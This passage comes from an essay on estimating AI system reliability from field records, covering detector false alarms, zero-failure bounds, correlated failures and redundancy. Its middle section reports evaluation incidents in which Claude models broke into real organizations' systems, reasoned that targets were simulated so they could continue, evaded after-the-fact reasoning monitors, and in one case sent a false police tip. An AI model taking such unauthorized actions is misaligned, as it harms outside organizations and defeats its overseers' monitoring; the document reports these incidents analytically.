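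These figures describe the people who come to ChatGPT, so they are part of its operational profile. They don't measure harms or bad replies, since a person in crisis may get good advice and call a helpline. The two columns of shares are also hard to compare. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

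The last column does concern failures, but it gives only relative changes. A 65% fall could mean that the share of non-compliant replies went from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI published absolute rates only for deliberately difficult tests, which it says don't represent ordinary traffic. On its test for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8% between the two versions of GPT-5, an 89% fall compared with the 65% estimated from real use. On the suicide test, they fell from 23% to 9%, or by 61%, which is close to the estimate from real use.

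The definition of a bad reply is unsettled. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that its categories and methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable with current ones.

No newer prevalence estimate appears to be public. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, is a benchmark, not a prevalence estimate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* summarizes the company's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, published in October 2026. Teenagers used it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures measure exposure but don't count harms.

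On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that the teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Its test used just over a dozen invented accounts. It can therefore show that alerts sometimes fail, but dividing its failures by OpenAI's usage figures would not give the failure rate for real families.

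### One real flag in a hundred

OpenAI says small differences in method can greatly change its estimates because the conversations it is counting are rare. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, the results would be:

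| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of the 10,099 flags, 99 are real, or about one in 100. If harm occurred in one conversation in 10,000, about 9% of flags would be real. To make half the flags real at the original rate of harm, the operator would have to cut false alarms from one in 1,000 harmless conversations to about one in 100,000.

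A large company could handle this many false alarms, since people could review all 10,099 flags in about 840 hours at five minutes each. The harmful conversations that the detector misses are a more serious problem. If it caught only half of the harmful conversations, it would raise about 10,050 flags instead of 10,099, and that drop would be hard to notice because the number of false alarms varies by about 100 by chance. Reviewers who read every flag would find 50 harmful conversations, but they could not tell from the flags whether the true total was 51 or 100.

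To measure how many cases a detector misses, the operator needs harmful conversations found without using that detector. Reading conversations at random would turn up one harmful conversation per 100,000. The operator can instead use past incidents or write its own examples, but a detector that performs well on these may still miss a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Security tests that reached real systems

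Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how much a later search of the records can find. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of its own security tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, because four of them affected the same organization. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed them. Anthropic had managed to reach two of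 the three organizations, and neither had detected anything, so a count of incidents based on complaints would have been zero.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, among further test runs with internet access, while gathering records for an outside investigation by the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from testing, training and other sources. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

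Because the company kept the records, it could return to a run seven months later with a question it had not thought to ask at the time. But the records don't give a meaningful harm rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because its denominator includes a huge number of runs in which nothing similar could have happened. Neither rate measures the risk to ordinary users, because the models in these tests were instructed to attack something and lacked the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic's view that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use is a judgement rather than a measurement.

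The count also depends on the unit the company uses and which incidents it includes. The company could count the same events as four incidents or seven runs, and a single run reached 15 outside systems. The total leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

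A more useful figure is how often a model causes harm once it is in the dangerous situation. In a simulated test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The overall rate of harm is the probability of harm in that situation multiplied by the chance that the situation arises. The incidents were rare mainly because the situation was rare. A similar mistake in setting up a system could make the incidents much more common without any change in the model.

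Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It based this conclusion partly on rerunning the models from chosen points in the original records with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, unless that evidence was unambiguous.

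Investigators can't replay most accidents in this way, so language models have an advantage here. The reruns also showed that a single record can be misleading. One research model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, which looked reassuring in July, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that most concerned Anthropic, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. An operator who measured this kind of monitor by the share of incidents it caught would therefore give it a good score despite this failure.

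In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers these much less severe, so they don't contradict the result of the larger search. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. A count of July's harms compiled in August would have missed it.

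### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose that an operator has perfect records and finds no harm at all. Let *p* be the true probability of a harmful failure on each demand. As before, the chance of getting through *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is very close to e^(−*np*), so

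*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 demands without failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the operator needs 3 million demands without failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million demands, and two raise it to 6.3 million. For 99% confidence with no failures, the requirement is 4.6 million.

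The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's larger search, which found all four known incidents. If the search catches any given incident with probability *s*, it catches all four with probability *s*⁴, which is 5% when *s* is 47%. So even if the four were a random sample, the search could miss about half of all such incidents. The four were not a random sample, because the people who designed the search already knew about them.

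### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could verify the dependability levels that designers of critical systems were aiming for. The best-known target, for civil airliners, was less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. A processor for urban trains had a target a thousand times stricter. Such targets can be reasonable because, even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

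By the formula above, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,500 hours a year would need about 860 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long it would take to see a failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the airliner target. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

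Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six faults from a program. They estimated that the program would have reached their target only after 23 faults had been removed, and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

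Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few demands in use and can be tested quickly, because testers can simulate a great deal of use in a short time. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time fell to 16 days. They added that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

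### What prior evidence adds

These calculations use only the record of operation, but an assessor usually knows more about a system, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior knowledge with the record. The choice of prior matters greatly when the record contains no failures. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after a million harm-free conversations the chance that the next million will also be harm-free is only about 50%.

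A more informative prior gives a better result, but the HIP-LLM example showed that a complete prior is hard to put into numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao lists among existing software reliability methods, requires only a partial prior. The assessor makes one or two statements that the evidence can support, and the method calculates the least favorable conclusion consistent with them.

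For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, before any use, that the rate of harm is at most one in 10 million. The goal is 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. The least favorable beliefs that fit the assessor's statement put 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million, where a clean record does the least to rule it out. With θ for the prior confidence, *a* for one in 10 million and *b* for one in a million, the confidence after *n* harm-free demands is at least

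θ(1 − *a*)^*n* ÷ [θ(1 − *a*)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

The number of demands needed to reach 95% depends on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Harm-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs a little over a quarter of the 3 million demands that the simple formula requires. In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough before seeing the record, so the record adds nothing. Anyone who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the assessor's conclusion.

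For the airliner target, every number in the second column is a thousand times larger and counts hours instead of demands. Even an assessor with 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times better than the target would need 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered combining different kinds of evidence and concluded that this would raise the levels of dependability people could verify, but not by enough.

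The prior contributes more if the assessor has grounds to believe that failure is impossible. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the system cannot fail, and knows nothing about the failure rate if it can. Before any use, the chance of a failure in the next *n* demands could be as high as 10%. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of one in the next *n* is at most 2.6%, whatever the unknown rate is. The earlier prior gave 50%, but most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial belief rather than the record.

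That kind of belief could be reasonable for a simple guard that blocks all payments above a limit, but it is hard to justify for the language model itself, because its sampled replies can vary widely.

For a model, prior evidence is more likely to come from earlier versions or related models. The simulated security test suggests using such evidence with caution. An assessor who had judged Claude Mythos 5 by Claude Opus 5 would have expected harmful actions about 30% of the time, rather than the 80% observed. Anthropic's checks before release also had not indicated misbehavior this severe.

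### How far a billion users help

Language-model services collect experience far faster than aircraft do. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had one conversation a week, the service would pass 3 million conversations in half an hour and 3 billion in three weeks. But people can judge only a limited number of them. At five minutes each, experts would need 250,000 hours to judge 3 million conversations, or about 140 years of full-time work for one person.

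A detector can greatly reduce the amount of reading. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 3,000 of the 3 million conversations, which experts could read in 250 hours. If none were harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 3/*n* divided by the share of harmful conversations that the detector catches. That is about one in a million if it catches 99%, and two in a million if it catches half. The bound is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of how much the detector misses. It also doesn't cover harms that leave no trace in the conversation, such as the battery fire.

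Frequent updates are the other difficulty, because the bound strictly applies only to a system that stays the same. In the Claude Code episode described earlier, Anthropic made at least six changes in under seven weeks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to be confident in a fix is to run the system for a long time without the fix causing a failure. If an update came after two weeks, experts who read 2,000 random conversations a week would have read 4,000 by then. If they found no harm, they could put the rate below about one in 1,300. A harm that took 72 days to surface, like the false police tip, would not be known until several versions later.

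Heavier use also requires a lower harm rate. At a billion conversations a week, a rate of one in a million means 1,000 harmful conversations a week. Operators would soon find a problem of that size in field data if people could recognize the harm. But an operator who wants less than one harm a week needs a rate below one in a billion. By the simple formula, supporting that claim takes 3 billion harm-free conversations, or three weeks of use. A service with a tenth of the traffic could have a rate ten times higher and would also need three weeks. To claim less than one harm a year, either service would need three harm-free years, and no provider is likely to leave its model and everything around it unchanged for that long.

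## What happens to the statistics when the same inputs cause the same failures?

The rule that *n* harm-free demands put the harm rate below about 3 ÷ *n* assumes that the demands are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Records of real use rarely meet this condition. Suppose a company changes its cancellation fee, but the assistant's document store still holds the old one. If 200 customers ask about the fee that week, nearly all may get the same wrong answer. The log then contains nearly 200 failures, but the operator has learned about only one fault. Likewise, 200 correct answers about the fee would be little evidence of how the assistant handles other questions.

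### How failures become linked

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share the same weaknesses. If two copies receive the same bad input, both are likely to fail, whereas two pumps of the same make seldom wear out on the same day. The copies also receive similar inputs. A news story can prompt thousands of people to ask the same question, and a product built on one prompt template sends that template with every request.

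Within a conversation, a wrong answer stays in the history that the model reads before its next reply, so it can lead to more wrong answers. An agent that retries a failed step often repeats the conditions that made it fail. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of five failures in a row would be one in 100,000. But if the agent can't do one step in ten, the chance is 10%, however often it retries. Zhao adds that separate users can unknowingly share things such as snapshots of retrieved documents, cached results and server routing.

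*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several explanations from earlier research for why failures cluster in older software. A system's inputs can drift into a failure region and stay there, so failures come in runs. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also get harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Similarly, if a customer rewords a question after a language model answers it wrongly, the new wording may still be in the failure region.

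Some of this dependence comes only from the mix of inputs. Suppose two customers ask about the cancellation fee in fresh sessions that share no cache or memory. If the assessor already knows how often the assistant gets that question wrong, one customer's outcome gives no further information about the other's. The two outcomes look linked in the log because both customers asked a question the assistant handles badly.

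Even when the assessor knows the inputs, failures can still depend on one another for other reasons. During Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, for example, some users got a run of degraded replies whatever they asked. Caches, earlier turns and memories kept between conversations can also link failures.

An operator needs different tests for failures that come from the inputs and failures that come from shared state. Replaying logged questions in fresh sessions keeps the mix of inputs but removes the shared state, so it can miss failures caused by a stale cache or a long history. To find those, the operator has to replay whole conversations in order, with the memory and documents the system had at the time.

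### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the dependent ones. Suppose a pilot produces *n* conversations in clusters of *m*, where each cluster comes from one event, such as a price change. Each conversation fails with probability *p*, so the variance of one outcome is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation *r*, and outcomes in different clusters are independent.

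1. Each cluster contributes *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of size *rv*. The variance of its number of failures is therefore *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].
2. There are *n*/*m* clusters, so the variance of the total number of failures is *nv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].
3. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the failure rate, *v*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] ÷ *n*.

With *N* independent conversations, the variance would be *v* ÷ *N*. The two are equal when

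*N* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Every conversation counts in full when *r* is 0, and each cluster counts as one observation when *r* is 1. For 2,000 conversations in clusters of 20 with *r* = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the effective sample size is about 299. If none of the conversations failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

If the assistant failed in 32% of conversations on one of every 16 topics and never failed on the others, its overall failure rate would be 2% and the correlation would be about 0.3. The next table gives the effective sample size of 2,000 conversations for other values of the correlation.

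| Cluster size | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,667 | 909 | 526 |
| 20 | 1,026 | 299 | 140 |
| 100 | 336 | 65 | 28 |

Even a weak correlation matters when the clusters are large, and one very large cluster can dominate the result. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 conversations came from a single event and the other 1,000 were unrelated. With *r* = 0.3, the effective sample size would be only 13. The operator would do better to report the event separately and estimate the ordinary failure rate from the other 1,000.

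Miller's results for Anthropic's models give some idea of realistic correlations. The benchmark MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore carried about as much information as 710 independent ones. The same calculation, assuming clusters of equal size, gives a correlation of about 0.5 for questions on the same passage in DROP and 0.1 in RACE-H.

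The 1% bound is approximate, because the formula matches variances and does not directly give the chance of seeing no failures. If failures are confined to a few topics, as in the example above, the bound is about 0.9%. If failure rates vary more smoothly between topics, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives about 0.5%. A bigger difficulty is that the operator cannot estimate *r* from a sample without failures, and so has to take a value from an earlier version or a similar service, or report the bound for several values.

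Clustering also matters more for predicting a later month's failure rate than for measuring the rate in the month sampled. A simple random sample from March's log gives a valid error bar for March's failure rate, however clustered the log is, because each draw is independent of the others. But if a price change caused 5% of March's conversations, about 100 of 2,000 sampled conversations will concern it. April will have different events, so for predicting April, those 100 conversations are closer to one observation of how the assistant handles a price change.

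### Asking the same question again

Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose multi-step tasks may need tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents.

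The hardest level of GAIA has 26 questions. GPT-5 with web search succeeded in 44.2% of its runs on them, with a correlation of 0.63 between runs of the same question. The 1,664 runs therefore have an effective sample size of about 41, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of 2.4 points. The paper's first confidence interval formula wrongly assumes this independence, although a later formula correctly separates the two sources of variation. More runs of the same 26 questions would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 26 ÷ 0.63, or about 41.

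For a fixed number of runs, adding new questions gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same ones. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between questions contribute five times as much variance as randomness between runs. Four runs on each of 100 questions then give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10.

A higher correlation can be good for users because it means the agent behaves more predictably on a given task. GPT-4o with search succeeded in 6.6% of its runs on the same 26 questions, with a correlation of 0.30, so GPT-5 was better and more consistent. But an assessor learns less from rerunning a more consistent agent.

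Repeating the same inputs shows how much a score depends on chance. *evalci* points out that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But asking the support assistant one refund question 100 times wouldn't show how it handles any other wording.

### Remedies for clustering

The simplest remedy is a clustered standard error. The assessor adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them, so failures that occur together widen the error bar. The assessor doesn't need to know *r* but does have to identify the clusters. A conversation may share a customer with some conversations, a prompt template with others and a news event with still others, and grouping by customer alone would ignore the other two links.

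The method also needs many clusters. *Position* (2025) argues against using error bars based on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Such error bars rely on the fact that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. With clustered data, it is safer to check the number of clusters than the number of data points. If the sample contains no failures, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly.

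When failures cluster in time, an assessor can use a block bootstrap. The assessor cuts the log into consecutive stretches, draws stretches at random (with repeats) to build thousands of artificial logs, and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. This keeps neighboring failures together, and the assessor doesn't need to know what linked them. Each block must be longer than the time over which failures stay correlated. OpenAI's monthly incident counts stayed correlated for up to three months. If wrong answers behaved the same way, a year of logs would contain only about four independent blocks.

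Hierarchical models, such as HIP-LLM and HiBayES, can make better use of small clusters, but they rely on the assumption that the next cluster will resemble the earlier ones. HIP-LLM also doesn't account for the order of tasks, so ten failures in a row give the same estimate as ten scattered failures.

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to account for the order of tasks. Its hidden Markov model assumes that a session is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly. Each state has its own success rate, and after each task the session stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities.

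Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks without resetting the conversation. They fitted a statistical model with three states to Claude's reading-comprehension session, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Claude had a 94% chance of staying in the worst state for the next task, so a bad spell would last about 16 tasks on average. For the same session, the version of the model that assumes independence gave a narrower range for Claude's reliability, and the researchers conclude that ignoring order may lead to overconfidence.

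The real sessions provide only weak evidence for this. On held-out results, the three-state model assigned the outcomes only about 1.24 times the probability that a one-state model did. Shuffling Claude's results should have removed any effect of order and narrowed the interval, but the interval widened slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 points. In a simulation with independent outcomes, the hidden-state model's interval was still almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's, so much of the extra width may come from the number of parameters the model has to estimate.

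The hidden-state model predicted clearly better in a simulation with strong dependence, so it could be useful where such dependence exists. It is not yet known whether ordinary conversations have it. Only one state was needed for Claude's coding session, while the pattern for GPT-5.2 was the opposite, with one state for reading and three for coding. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say that sessions built from benchmarks are not direct evidence of how context accumulates in real use.

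Zhao considers none of these methods suitable for every case, and the choice depends on what links the outcomes. The operator can investigate that link only if its records preserve the order of messages, the boundaries between conversations, the points where the system reset, and identifiers for shared customers, incidents and servers.

### When a clean record stops helping

An assessor may suspect dependence without being able to measure it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what such an assessor can conclude from tests without failures. Their model has two parameters. One is *x*, the PFD, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

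(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]^(*n* − 1)

If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent and the chance of a clean record reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n*. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − *x* for any number of tests. A system with a PFD of 1% would then have a 99% chance of passing every test, whether it faced ten or ten million.

Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the PFD is at most one in 100,000, and wants to know whether it is below one in 10,000. The assessor also allows a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated, but can't say how strongly. Salako and Zhao's approach, a form of the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier, gives the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs.

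| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

If we allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then collapses. This happens because even a good system, with a PFD of one in 100,000, would probably have failed at least once in 500,000 independent tests. By that point, perfectly correlated tests of a worse system better explain the clean record. In practice, the tests might all be unusually easy, or the oracle might be missing failures.

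A few failures can therefore leave the assessor more confident than none, as Salako and Zhao show in their other paper. Failures separated by successes rule out perfect correlation, so confidence can then grow with further successes. Consecutive failures help less, and the assessor needs much more testing after them. Confidence also doesn't collapse if the assessor has reason to believe that the system may contain no faults. If the 75% in the example referred to a fault-free system, confidence would level off at about 94%, but such a belief is hard to justify for a language model.

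The collapse is a worst case. An assessor who can rule out near-perfect correlation, for instance by checking that the tests cover many unrelated topics, would not have to assume it. The model is also crude, because it links each demand only to the one before and can't represent software updates or an event that recurs every month. Still, the result gives operators a reason to check a long record with no failures. If reviewers have found no failures in half a million conversations, the operator can mix in some known failures and see whether the reviewers catch them.

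### Three Waymo cars in one closure

Self-driving cars are a different kind of AI system, with better records of exposure and harm. Waymo's own figures show that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found an 81% reduction over about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles.

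On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

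Cars that run the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake, because human drivers differ in habits and experience. Three human drivers might also have missed the closure, but their mistakes would have been less closely linked. Each of the three entries is a separate event for the road crew, but the engineers learn little more about the software from all three than from one.

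The weakness had also appeared before. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections.

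None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers only injury crashes on city streets, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains. A freeway closure that injures nobody can't affect it. Averages can also hide differences among the places they cover. In the insurers' study, Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

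Clustering doesn't explain Waymo's low crash count either. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Even if clustering made the variance of the Waymo count ten times larger, a 95% interval would run from roughly 100 to 270 crashes, still far below 1,026. But a claim that the cars can handle every kind of road closure would need evidence from many different closures, which more miles on ordinary streets would not provide.

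### Attackers who look for failing inputs

Some people deliberately search for inputs that make language models fail, and they share what they find. Corrections for clustering don't account for this, because they assume that future clusters will come from the same source as past ones, while an attacker chooses the next input after seeing which earlier ones worked.

In the formula for the PFD, each input contributes its frequency in use multiplied by its chance of failure, *P*(*x*) × *q*(*x*). An attacker can raise an input's frequency without changing the assistant or its chance of failure. Suppose an assistant always fails on one odd request, which ordinary users send once in a billion conversations, so that it adds one in a billion to the PFD. If somebody posts the request online, it might turn up in 10,000 of the next 10 million conversations. It would then add one in 1,000 to the PFD,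 a million times as much as before.

The weakness behind the account takeovers through Meta's support assistant was reportedly months old. A failure rate from the earlier logs could have been accurate for those months and still been useless for predicting the takeovers. Shared weights also make it easier for attackers to find inputs that cause failures. They can experiment from their own accounts, and an input that works there is likely to work elsewhere if the surrounding system is the same.

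Attackers also react to defenses. If an operator blocks one input, the number of successful attacks may fall until someone finds a variation that gets through. A month without successful attacks could mean that the defense works, that attackers are still searching, or that nobody tried. For these reasons, Zhao treats security as a separate claim, which needs adversarial testing and reasoning about the worst an attacker could do.

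Field data can still show how long past attacks went unnoticed, how many accounts they affected and how quickly the operator repaired the weakness. Operators can also record how much effort hired testers need to find a failure. If a tester finds one in 40 hours, a similarly skilled attacker could probably find one in about the same time. If the tester finds nothing in 40 hours, the operator has learned much less, because someone more skilled or more patient may still find a failure, and even a single one can be shared with other attackers.

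## Does adding a second model or a checker make failure much rarer?

Suppose a support assistant gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 conversations, and the operator adds a second model that also fails once in 1,000. Both will fail together only once in a million conversations if their failures are independent, but the second model adds nothing if both always fail on the same conversations. The operator therefore needs to know the rate of coincident failure, in which two or more components fail on the same demand.

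The simplest second component is another copy of the first. It shares the first one's weaknesses, but it can still help if its circumstances differ slightly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, in which running two loosely synchronized copies masked 82% of the failures caused by software. Many of those failures depended on a particular internal state that the other machine did not share. In another experiment they cite, researchers changed a failing input a little and tried again. Depending on the fault, the retry failed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. Rewording a customer's question and asking the same model again could be equally unpredictable. (Switching providers during an outage, covered earlier, is a separate matter.)

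### Easy demands and hard demands

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that using different components usually doesn't solve the problem, even when they are developed independently.

Their argument starts with the difficulty of a demand, θ(*x*), which is the probability that a component fails on demand *x* if it is picked at random from all those a given development process might produce. The derivation has three steps.

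1. Two components picked separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². For any particular demand, then, their failures are independent.
2. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the chance that both fail on the next one is the average of θ² over the operational profile.
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

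P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplication gives only the first term. Because the variance can't be negative, multiplication never overestimates coincident failure under these assumptions. It is exact only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose 99% of demands are easy and each component fails on them with probability 0.001, while the other 1% are hard and each component fails on them with probability 0.5.

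| | Share of demands | One component fails | Both fail | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.00599 | 0.0025 | |

Each component fails about once in 167 demands. Both fail together once in 400 demands, which is 70 times as often as the roughly once in 28,000 expected if their failures were independent. Almost all of these joint failures come from the hard 1% of demands. If the first component has failed, the demand was probably a hard one, so the second has a 42% chance of failing too. Adding the second component therefore makes failure 2.4 times rarer, rather than the 167 times expected under independence.

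That calculation also assumes that the system succeeds whenever either component does. This is realistic for a reactor protection system in which either of two channels can shut down the plant. But if two models give a customer different refund deadlines, something has to choose between them. A common solution is a majority vote among three or more models. In the example above, a vote among three components would fail on 0.50% of demands, compared with 0.60% for a single component. Adding more voters would not help with the hard demands, because a majority of any odd number would still be wrong on half of them. If each component failed on 60% of hard demands, a vote among three would fail on about 65% of them, which is worse than using one component.

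The same formula applies to asking one model the same question twice in fresh sessions, with θ(*x*) replaced by the model's chance of failing on that question. Asking again helps when the model got the first answer wrong by chance, but not when it nearly always gets the question wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of versions a development process could produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues add that assessors can rarely estimate the variance for a new system, since they would need many independently developed versions to learn how difficult each demand is. They conclude that assessors cannot infer that a system fails once in a million demands because its two versions each fail once in a thousand, so they have to measure the combined system.

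### Components with different weaknesses

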